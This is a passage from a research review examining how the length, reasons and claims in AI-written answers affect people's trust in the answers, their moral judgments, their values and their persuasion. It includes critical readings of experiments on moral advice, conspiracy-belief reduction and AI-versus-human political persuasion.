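Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and the model's working increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only in part. The argument for the answer increased acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, which resembles the pattern in Kim and colleagues. But the full working left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, so on these numbers it made people slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so chance alone could shift any of these percentages by about 10 points. The most promising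 result came from showing arguments on both sides, which increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Si and colleagues had also found that showing both sides reduced overreliance.

The most recent model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 24 professionals check 15 GPT-5 replies to reasoning problems. The replies were 42 to 150 words long, and seven of the replies contained a planted error. Participants recognized wrong replies as wrong 54 percent of the time when the reply was of medium length, but only 25 percent of the time when it was short and 31 percent when it was long. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be best for spotting mistakes. The evidence is thin, because they sorted the replies by length afterwards instead of writing each one at three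 lengths. With only seven wrong replies across three groups, one unusually easy problem could produce the whole pattern.

Explanations can also make people think they understand a model better than they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how the 2023 model GPT-4 would answer related questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests a possible reason for this misplaced trust. People in that study trusted a model more when they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning on the screen was flawed.

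None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, but explained answers are still the norm. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, was more concise than many newer models, including GPT-5, on prompts where a brief reply is enough.

### From trusting an answer to changing a view

People can accept the crash figures cited in support of a car ban and still oppose the ban. The exam questions that Steyvers and colleagues used are especially unlike such a debate, because most participants knew little about the subject and had no stake in the answer. On a contested issue, people have their own views and values, and may compare an AI's reasons with them.

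In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 Americans to rate factual claims and opinions from an online debating forum on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI's reply. Less detailed replies had one source and one key fact, while more detailed ones had at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. The tone was hesitant, neutral or emphatic. The AI was always right about the factual claims. It supported participants' initial answers on the opinions half the time and opposed them half the time.

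After reading the replies, participants agreed with the AI 80.0 percent of the time on factual questions, up from 63.3 percent, and 65.2 percent of the time on opinion questions, up from 50.0 percent. The AI took each side of the opinion questions equally often, so random changes in people's answers can't explain the rise there. That rise is in the share of answers that agreed with the AI, not in points on the attitude scale.

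More detailed replies changed people's beliefs more, and detailed replies in a neutral tone changed them most. Emphatic replies also moved people's ratings but were less likely to make them switch sides. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that "sure" inspires more confidence than "somewhat sure", but the neutral replies in Wu and colleagues contained no words about certainty. Readers may already take a plain statement as confident, so words like "undoubtedly" may add little or seem pushy.

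The result for detail comes from facts and opinions analysed together, and even the less detailed replies contained a fact and a source. It suggests that extra detail can move opinions, but it doesn't show how a bare verdict would compare. How much explanations matter may depend on the topic, since Danry and colleagues found that they added to the effect of a label for news but not clearly for trivia. If people need more convincing on subjects they care about, reasons could matter more for attitudes than for quiz questions.

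Overreliance also has no direct equivalent for attitudes. Kim and colleagues could count how often an explanation led someone to a wrong answer. Researchers can measure how far a longer argument moves people on whether a city should ban cars, and check whether its factual claims are true, but they have no answer key for marking the new attitude right or wrong. Experiments on moral advice compare advice with and without reasons on questions where people's own values are at stake.

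## Moral advice with and without reasons

### The footbridge dilemma

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. You are on a footbridge above the track, next to a stranger heavy enough to stop the trolley, and the only way to save the five is to push the stranger to his death. Philosophers use this footbridge dilemma because two serious moral views disagree about it. Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences and prefer one death to five. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing one person as a means of saving others, are wrong even when they lead to a better result. In the milder switch dilemma, you can save the five by diverting the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person.

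Many people would pull the switch to divert the trolley but would not push the stranger off the footbridge. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found that, before hearing from any AI, 65 percent of participants in Japan accepted the sacrifice in the switch dilemma and 27 percent accepted it in the footbridge dilemma.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice, which influenced people even when they knew it came from a chatbot. According to the research institute bidt, 767 people took part. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* reports that 80 percent of them said the advice hadn't influenced their answers. The researchers also asked people what they would have decided without the advice, and said in an interview with the University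 of Southern Denmark that even these answers differed depending on which advice people had read.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same three researchers then tested whether people follow moral advice more readily when it includes an argument. They asked 1,269 people about the footbridge dilemma. Each person read one of eight versions of the advice, which varied in whether it was for or against pushing, whether it included an argument, and whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. People followed advice with an argument no more readily than advice without one, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to the human adviser. The paper's 2026 journal version is titled *Justification optional*.

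Everyone in this experiment received advice, so it measures influence as the gap between the answers of people told that pushing is right and those of people told that it is wrong. It can't show how far either group moved from what they would have said without advice. Each group had only about 160 people. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent interval for how much an argument widens the gap would extend about 10 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a modest increase in influence from giving reasons.

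### Why arguments might add so little

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma between two unpleasant options because it spares them the work of choosing, whoever it comes from and whether or not it includes an argument. In a dissertation of four studies at the University of Regensburg, Wolff similarly concludes that people readily use AI advice to save effort. Advice that opposed people's first decision unsettled that decision about equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

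If people mainly want to escape a terrible choice, advice should matter less when the choice is less terrible. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas instead. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point slider between the selfish and the altruistic option. In the first study, with 189 people, answers were 13 to 15 points more selfish after selfish advice from GPT-4o than after altruistic advice. The effect was similar whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Advice can therefore move people even when the choice is hardly agonising, although they may still follow it partly to save effort.

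Trust in the adviser doesn't explain the effect either. In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. Landes and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless answers, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. These people trusted the chatbot much less, but its later advice on the dilemma changed their judgments at least as much as it changed the others'. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar result among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice.

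Another possibility is that the arguments in the footbridge experiment were too weak to help. The third study by Landes and colleagues addresses this and is also the best evidence here on length. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option. For one group, GPT-4o added good reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. For a second group, it added a neutral restatement of the dilemma of about the same length. A third group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price. The table's figure for good reasons is calculated from the reported averages.

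| Text after the recommendation | Points moved toward the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Good reasons | about 10 |
| Restatement of the dilemma | 6.9 |
| Absurd reasons | −6.9 |

Advice with good reasons had an effect about 3 points larger than advice with no reasons, with a 95 percent interval from roughly −1 to 7. Landes and colleagues conclude that good reasons were no more persuasive than none, because this difference was not statistically significant. But the interval is wide enough that good reasons might add nothing or might double the effect of the recommendation. It is safer to conclude that a recommendation without reasons accounts for much of the effect of advice with good reasons, and quite possibly most of it.

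Absurd reasons backfired, which shows that people weren't following the recommendation blindly. Landes and colleagues think participants checked whether the advice seemed good enough and then deferred to it. This fits the theory of shortcuts better than the theory of careful reading, since good reasons should sway a careful reader more than padding does. Participants did rate the good reasons as better and were more likely to report that these had made them rethink their answer. But as with other ratings of how convincing a message is, the higher ratings didn't come with a clearly larger change of view.

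Reasons may also add little because people can think of them on their own. The footbridge dilemma itself contains the argument that one death is better than five, and it is obvious why $300 is better than $200. Advice that only says "sell it online" may bring the argument to mind almost as well as four sentences do. If so, reasons would matter more when they contain new information, which also fits Coppock's account of persuasion. The good reasons seemed to participants to contain more new considerations than the restatement, but these were still fairly obvious.

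### An experiment in which reasons helped

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in Russia. The 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, most of them variations on the trolley problem. One group answered alone. Another heard six actors, posing as fellow participants, give unanimous answers on a video call. Two more groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed to be an autonomous AI. It gave one group only its answers and the other group its answers with one or two sentences of ethical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the "AI" chose the option that most people would reject.

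People who heard the justifications conformed 0.80 SD more than those who heard only the answers, and nearly as much as those who faced the human majority. Several features of the design could explain why this large effect appeared here and not in the other experiments. The answers were deliberately unpopular, and people may want a reason before they accept one that seems wrong to them. Participants also gave their own answers aloud, so a respectable justification could have made an unpopular answer less embarrassing to give.

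The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because each group had only about 40 people. The outcome is also hard to interpret. Venerina and colleagues scored conformity as closeness to "predicted" answers, which they say came from the group that answered alone. But they wrote the AI's answers to oppose that group's, so closeness to the group should indicate resistance to the AI. They may have reversed the answers before scoring them, but they don't mention this in their description of the method.

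### Older adults and counterarguments

Tamura and colleagues tested whether an argument can overturn a judgment people have already made. They recruited 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83. Each participant rated the sacrifice in the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a 6-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing a case against that answer from five perspectives. Participants read the case aloud and rated the dilemma again. The table shows the percentage who switched between the inappropriate and appropriate sides of the scale.

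| Dilemma | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 to 83 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23.2 | 39.2 | 32.3 |
| Footbridge | 32.1 | 40.5 | 36.9 |

About a third of all participants, and about 40 percent of the older ones, reversed their judgment. The age difference in reversals was not statistically significant (p = .08), although older adults moved significantly further along the scale in the switch dilemma. Age was also confounded with experience, since 84 percent of the students had used a language model before, compared with 12 percent of the older group. Older adults who reversed their footbridge judgment scored lower on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

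The study had no control group. Everyone saw a counterargument, so nobody knows how much of the headline figure comes from people who would have switched sides if simply asked again. Moving from 3 to 4 counts as a reversal, and someone who is unsure can easily make that move by chance. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment, as the "cheap way out" explanation predicts, but random switching would produce the same pattern. The study also had no group that was told only "ChatGPT disagrees with you", so it can't show whether the five perspectives had any effect beyond the disagreement.

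### Conversations with a model that has a moral outlook

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether language models change people's broader moral leanings, such as how utilitarian they are, rather than just their answer to one dilemma. They gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles and another utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, usually in two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

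The measure of moral inclination, called process dissociation, uses two kinds of dilemma. In ten of them, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the two moral views conflict. In the other ten, the harmful act would do too little good to justify it, so both views reject it. Let *C* be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the views conflict and *A* the share they reject when the views agree. The method assumes that a person whose utilitarian thinking decides the answer rejects the act only when the views agree, whereas one whose deontological thinking decides it rejects the act every time. This gives two scores:

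- Utilitarian inclination: *U* = *A* − *C*
- Deontological inclination: *D* = *C* ÷ (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects 90 percent of the acts when the views agree and 50 percent when they conflict. Then *U* is 0.40 and *D* is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83. If they later reject only 30 percent when the views conflict, *U* rises to 0.60 and *D* falls slightly, to 0.75. Unlike counting "push" answers, this method can distinguish someone who cares more about consequences from someone who cares less about harming people.

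The results below are on a standardised scale, where 1 is about one SD.

| Model and score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model: deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model: utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model: deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian model: utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

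Each model raised the matching score by more than 0.8. Lyu and colleagues describe the effects two weeks later as strong, with only slight decay. That is fair for the utilitarian score, where the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.94 to 0.77, but the gap in the deontological score shrank by about two-fifths, from 0.90 to 0.52.

Unlike this experiment, the second one included a group who judged the dilemmas without an AI. Among its 274 American participants, the deontological model raised deontological scores by 0.77 SD compared with that group, and the utilitarian model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 SD.

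The evidence that they changed people's general moral outlook is weaker, because the scores came from the same 20 dilemmas that people had just discussed. Someone who accepted the model's verdict on each dilemma would show a large change in "inclination" without having adopted any principle. Even two weeks later, people might have been remembering their earlier answers.

The second experiment is a better test because participants also rated 11 policies that the models hadn't mentioned, including compulsory vaccination and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much the deontological model lowered support for these policies by first raising participants' deontological inclination. These indirect effects on agreement ranged from −0.20 to −0.52 points on a 7-point scale and were statistically significant for 10 of the 11 policies. None of the utilitarian model's indirect effects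 was significant. But an indirect effect partly reflects the correlation between inclination and policy views, which religion or personality could produce without any influence from the AI. A direct comparison of policy support between the groups would be more convincing.

Neither experiment included a model that gave verdicts without reasons. Landes and colleagues' results suggest that such a model might have produced much of the same shift.

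### Judgments, inclinations and values

The most direct study of values is *Deflecting the Value Compass*. Its 200 American participants advised people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job far from a partner's preferred city. After each dilemma, they filled in part of a standard questionnaire, rating how similar they were to people with different priorities. The researchers compared how much weight each participant gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, and to social ones, such as tradition and care for others.

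For the middle dilemma, three-quarters of the participants discussed it with late 2025 or 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI text of about 350 words. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value, but the people who had a conversation still shifted toward personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the 6-point scale, compared with the readers. The difference had disappeared after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The conversation may have brought certain values to mind for a few minutes without changing how much people cared about them.

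The number of words people received didn't predict how far their values shifted. Claude's first replies were more than twice as long as Gemini's (a median of 191 words versus 87), but the shifts were similar. This is weak evidence that length makes no difference, because the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.1 points per 100 words or more. At that rate, 400 extra words would account for the entire shift.

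*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* measured only how immoral people found specific acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated the acts, and a chatbot then argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. The participants later rated the same acts again. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a 9-point scale and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms also drifted down, from 5.58 to 5.38. Subtracting that drift leaves an effect of about 0.47 points at both times, although the paper describes the effect as growing over time.

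Choosing the chatbot's direction from the first rating creates another problem, because regression to the mean would move ratings in that direction too. The researchers say additional analyses ruled this out. The most reassuring check would compare the discussed acts with undiscussed acts that had equally extreme first ratings.

The table compares what each study measured and whether it included a bare verdict.

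| Study | What people rated | Anything beyond the questions discussed? | Bare verdict for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | One act | No | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues | Everyday dilemmas | No | Yes, padded to equal length |
| Venerina and colleagues | 18 dilemmas | No | Yes |
| Tamura and colleagues | Two dilemmas | No | No |
| *Brief chatbot interactions* | Immorality of specific acts | No | No |
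| Lyu and colleagues | 20 dilemmas and 11 policies | Yes, the policies | No |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Value priorities | Yes | No |

The studies that compare reasons with a bare verdict measure only people's judgments about the dilemmas in question. The studies that look beyond those dilemmas don't test a bare verdict, so none of these studies can show whether reasons change values more than a verdict does.

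### Separating length from the verdict

An experiment that closed this gap would need at least six groups, all answering the same moral question:

1. No advice.
2. A bare verdict.
3. A verdict followed by a long, neutral restatement of the question.
4. A verdict with short reasons.
5. A verdict with long reasons, matched in length to the restatement.
6. The same long reasons with no verdict.

Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of extra words that add no reasons. Comparing groups 3 and 5 would show the effect of reasons when length is held constant, and comparing groups 5 and 6 would show what the verdict adds to the reasons. Half of each group should receive advice or reasons for one side and half for the other, so that researchers don't mistake a general drift in opinion for persuasion. To find out whether values changed, researchers would also need to ask about dilemmas the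 AI never mentioned, use a values questionnaire, and repeat both some weeks later.

Such an experiment would need about 830 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two of these groups. This assumes that reasons add 3 points to the effect of a verdict, as the estimates from Landes and colleagues suggest, and that people's answers vary as much as they did in that study.

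## Experiments that shorten the AI's arguments

Two research teams have shortened an AI's messages and measured how much this weakened their effect. In one experiment, halving the AI's text made no detectable difference to how much it reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In the other, cutting its messages by about four-fifths removed nearly a third of its effect on political attitudes. The second experiment cut a much larger share of the text and had a long delay before every reply, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

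### Removing one ingredient at a time

Conversations with an AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues wanted to know which part of the conversation is responsible. In their first study, they changed one feature of a version that had worked before for each group of participants. If belief falls less when a feature is missing, that feature contributes to the effect.

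American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4, which had been given their reasons and rating, and rated the sentence again. The analysis covers 1,290 people, whose first ratings averaged 82.

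| Version | What changed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI argues against the theory with reasons and evidence | 333 |
| Concise | The AI keeps its replies as short as it can while still being persuasive | 137 |
| No Facts | The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI informs people about the evidence and doesn't try to persuade them | 127 |
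| Overt | Participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to change their mind | 132 |
| Adversarial | Participants learn that they will be debating the AI | 131 |

Another 301 people had the baseline conversation, but the researchers measured belief slightly differently, changing either the wording of the sentence or the timing of the first rating.

The No Facts instruction prohibited counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and any persuasion based on reasons, but it told the AI to make clear that it considered the theory false. Participants in this group therefore received a verdict padded with stories and sympathy, similar to the padded verdict that Landes and colleagues used for moral advice.

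### Half the words, with no detectable loss

The table shows what the AI wrote over a whole conversation and how far belief fell. The differences in the last column are adjusted for people's first ratings, so they don't exactly match the gaps between the raw falls.

| Version | Words | Claims | Claims per 100 words | Fall in belief | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
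| Baseline | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 | |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | 1,340 | 33.2 | 2.5 | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| No Facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

Belief fell slightly more with the Concise AI than with the baseline AI, although the Concise AI wrote 52 percent fewer words and made 32 percent fewer claims. The interval for the difference runs from a fall 1.5 points smaller to one 6.9 points larger. The regression that Costello and colleagues planned in advance, which allows the spread of answers to differ between groups, gives a somewhat wider interval, from a fall about 2.0 points smaller to one about 7.5 points larger.

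Costello and colleagues warn that these comparisons could detect only large differences. Each had 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the baseline's 10.9.

The result is still informative despite the low power. Because the estimated effect of the Concise version was above the baseline, a large loss fits the data poorly. Costello and colleagues put the probability that the Concise version kept at least three-quarters of the baseline effect at 99.8 percent. They can't claim that the two versions were equally effective, because the data are also compatible with a substantial advantage for the shorter one, which is why it failed an equivalence test.

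Telling the AI to argue without facts or reasons had a much clearer effect. Belief fell by only 3.8 points (interval 1.4 to 6.3), and among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7 percent ended below it, compared with 16.5 percent for the baseline. Even 3.8 points may overstate the AI's effect, since this study had no control group, and ratings in the control group of the team's second study fell by 1.4 points. Subtracting 1.4 points from both declines leaves about 9.5 points for the baseline and 2.4 for No Facts, roughly a quarter as much.

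The No Facts conversations were also 40 percent longer than the Concise ones but persuaded people far less, which suggests that people weren't simply impressed by the amount of text. But the comparison can't show how few facts are enough, because the No Facts instruction also removed reasoning. Costello and colleagues make the same point in their supplement.

The Just-the-Facts AI made 7 more claims per conversation than the baseline but reduced belief by about the same amount. The interval for the difference includes a gain or loss of 3 points, so this is weak evidence that extra claims had stopped helping.

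### What the AI cut when told to be brief

When GPT-4 wrote more concisely, it cut back more on building rapport than on evidence. Costello and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. Compared with the baseline, the Concise messages scored 0.35 SD lower on facts and evidence and 1.12 SD lower on building rapport and finding common ground. The Just-the-Facts messages scored even lower on rapport, 1.42 SD below the baseline, and they also showed no detectable loss of persuasive effect.

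So the conversations in the Concise group were shorter but kept most of their evidence. We can learn little from them about what would happen if an AI kept its friendly remarks and dropped half of its facts.

The No Facts AI replaced evidence with stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling. Only 2 percent of its first messages cited a credible source, compared with 80 percent for the baseline. It encouraged participants to think about other people in 91 percent of first messages, compared with 54 percent. It told one person who believed that the Illuminati control the world that doing so would be like organising a potluck dinner for thousands of guests. It asked another to consider how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, let alone a global group over centuries. The point about secrecy is a reasoned argument against the theory, so the instruction didn't remove all reasoning. A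 stricter version might have been even less effective.

When asked to explain their final rating, 5 percent of the No Facts group credited the AI's evidence or logic, compared with 35 percent of the other participants. In the No Facts group, 24 percent complained that the AI was superficial or off topic, compared with 4 percent of the others.

Across the versions that changed the AI's instructions, belief fell about 4.9 points more when the AI's first message scored 1 SD higher on facts and evidence, and 3.2 points more when it scored 1 SD higher on citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and empathy had no clear relationship with the change in belief. These are correlations, because the AI chose its strategy in response to what each person had written, but they agree with the randomised comparison.

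The effect of the number of claims is harder to interpret. Costello and colleagues extracted the claims from 2,126 conversations across their two studies and sorted them into six types. Nearly half of the claims in the first study were specific and empirical, such as the claim that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge. Each extra claim of this type was associated with a fall in belief that was 0.003 points smaller, with an interval from 0.10 points smaller to 0.09 points larger. Based on that interval, ten more such claims would change the fall in belief by at most about 1 point in either direction.

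This is compatible with the finding about facts and evidence because the two measures capture different things. GPT-4o gave a high score for facts and evidence when a message contradicted the person's own claims, exposed flaws in their logic or offered another explanation. A message can do this with a few well-chosen facts. In the baseline group, first messages with more claims scored somewhat lower on facts and evidence (a correlation of −0.30). Logical claims were also relatively persuasive. One example is that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. When logical claims made up 10 percentage points more of a conversation, belief fell by about 1.5 points more.

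Costello and colleagues therefore suggest that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount of it. This would explain why the Concise AI could drop a third of its claims without an obvious loss of persuasiveness. But their evidence is weaker than the comparison between versions, because they did not randomise the number of claims within a version. The AI may have made more claims to people who had complicated theories or kept objecting, which could hide a real benefit of extra claims.

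### An AI against debaters and canvassers

The other experiment, in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), was designed to test whether an AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. British adults rated one of ten statements about UK policy, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders were leading models of 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to concentrate on information, which Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective in their 2025 experiments.

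The researchers gave the human persuaders strong incentives and, in most groups, a chance to prepare.

| Persuader | Number | Background and preparation | Effect in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Survey participants with no preparation | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
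| Tournament winners | 87 | The best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semifinalists or better in major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | The same debaters after 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

In the same analysis, the AI's effect was about 13 percentage points, well above that of every group, even though the debaters had chosen the policy statements they expected to argue best. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each person, none of the 275 laypeople and debaters had a larger effect than the AI.

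The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more claims, up from about 3 per conversation to between 4 and 5. Their effect grew by 1.0 percentage points, but the interval was −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have made no difference.

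Debating style didn't explain the gap. In 71 percent of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI beat them by 6.0 pp. The more obvious difference was in length and speed. Elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. The chat software slowed the humans somewhat, since they couldn't paste prepared text or start typing before their partner replied.

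### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained AI, which had to write as little and as slowly as a debater. Software could easily delay each reply by about 92 seconds, with some random variation. Length was harder to control, because when the researchers asked for about 51 words, some models regularly wrote more and others wrote less.

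Their solution was to change the requested length every day. Let *E* be the debaters' average message length, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of the planned conversations already collected. The next day's request is

*request* = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Suppose the goal is 51 words per message and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations. The formula gives (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, the length the model's remaining messages must average to bring its overall average to 51. In practice, the constrained AI averaged 55 words. The method matches only average length, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

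The constraint reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (interval 2.8 to 5.5). In this study, the unconstrained AI was 4.1 pp ahead of the coached debaters, but the constrained AI's lead was 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is good evidence of a tie, because both groups had more than 1,000 conversations and the interval excludes a gap of 2 pp.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the constrained AI was also slow. With six replies, a typical number in these conversations, participants would have spent about nine minutes waiting. Some may have lost interest, and others may have used the time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to examine and answer an argument. Separating the effects of length and speed would require an AI that sends short messages quickly and one that sends long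 messages slowly.

People's ratings of their partner offer some evidence that content mattered. The constrained AI scored about 12 points lower out of 100 than the unconstrained one on the strength of its arguments and on how much people felt they had learned. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment were 6 to 7 points lower, while people rated the constrained AI about 7.5 points more human. A delay alone should mainly make a conversation less enjoyable, so the larger difference in learning suggests that people noticed they were getting less information. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and those who hadn't been persuaded might have rated the arguments lower for that reason.

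### Whether claims matter more than words

The constrained AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without the constraint. To see whether this could explain its weaker effect, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasive effect against the number of claims for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. They used a logarithmic scale for claims, where 5 and 10 are as far apart as 20 and 40. A straight line through the 13 points accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

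In a statistical model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. It also accounted for most of the difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. In a model that controlled for the number of claims and excluded the constrained AI, humans were 0.9 percentage points less persuasive than AI, with an interval from −3.0 to 1.1.

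These results favor the number of claims over word count as an explanation, but they don't prove that claims cause the effect. The 13 groups differed in skill, motivation, speed and writing style as well as in the number of claims. Longer arguments also tend to contain more claims, so the effects of length and claims are hard to separate statistically.

The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters is especially hard to explain by the number of claims alone, because the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters only 4 or 5. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the constrained AI in their model, humans appeared 1.4 pp more persuasive than an AI with the same claim count (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The debaters may have chosen better claims, or the long delays may have reduced the AI's persuasiveness more than that of a partner who was clearly human. Participants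 rated the constrained AI as more human than the fast one, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim could add a little weight to the case. A longer list could also be more likely to include the one point a particular reader cares about. Or people could take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, as the older research on shortcuts proposes. The second reason resembles Costello and colleagues' view that the right evidence matters most, since an AI that doesn't know which fact will work can improve its chances by offering many.

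Accuracy seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between groups, while the number of all claims accounted for 89 percent. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This fits the idea that people respond to the quantity of claims as a cue, but it also fits the simpler idea that a false claim works like a true one on people who can't tell them apart.

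### Can both results be right?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding of either team. It assumes that the whole 4.2 pp loss in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment came from having fewer claims, and that persuasive effect follows the logarithm of the number of claims. On that assumption, cutting claims by a given proportion always costs the same number of points:

*loss* = *b* × ln(claims before ÷ claims after)

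Here ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is a constant that sets how much claims matter. The fall from 37 claims to 12 gives its value:

*b* = 4.2 ÷ ln(37 ÷ 12) = 4.2 ÷ 1.126 = 3.73

Halving the number of claims would then cost about 2.6 pp. The Concise AI went from 26.2 claims to 17.7, so its predicted loss is

3.73 × ln(26.2 ÷ 17.7) = 3.73 × 0.392 = 1.5 pp

The same formula also applies to two other versions in Costello and colleagues' study. The table compares its predictions with the study's results, both as differences from the baseline.

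| Version | Claims (baseline 26.2) | Predicted difference | Observed difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 17.7 | −1.5 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | 33.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| No Facts | 7.1 | −4.9 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |

All three predictions fall within the observed intervals. The predicted loss for No Facts is lower than the observed loss, which is expected because the AI had to leave out reasoning as well as facts.

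The prediction for Concise is only just inside its interval. If brevity reduced the arguments' effect by 1.5 points, a study like this one would show a gain of 2.7 points or more only about 3 or 4 times in 100. The two experiments are therefore only barely compatible, and the Concise instruction probably reduced the effect by less than the formula implies.

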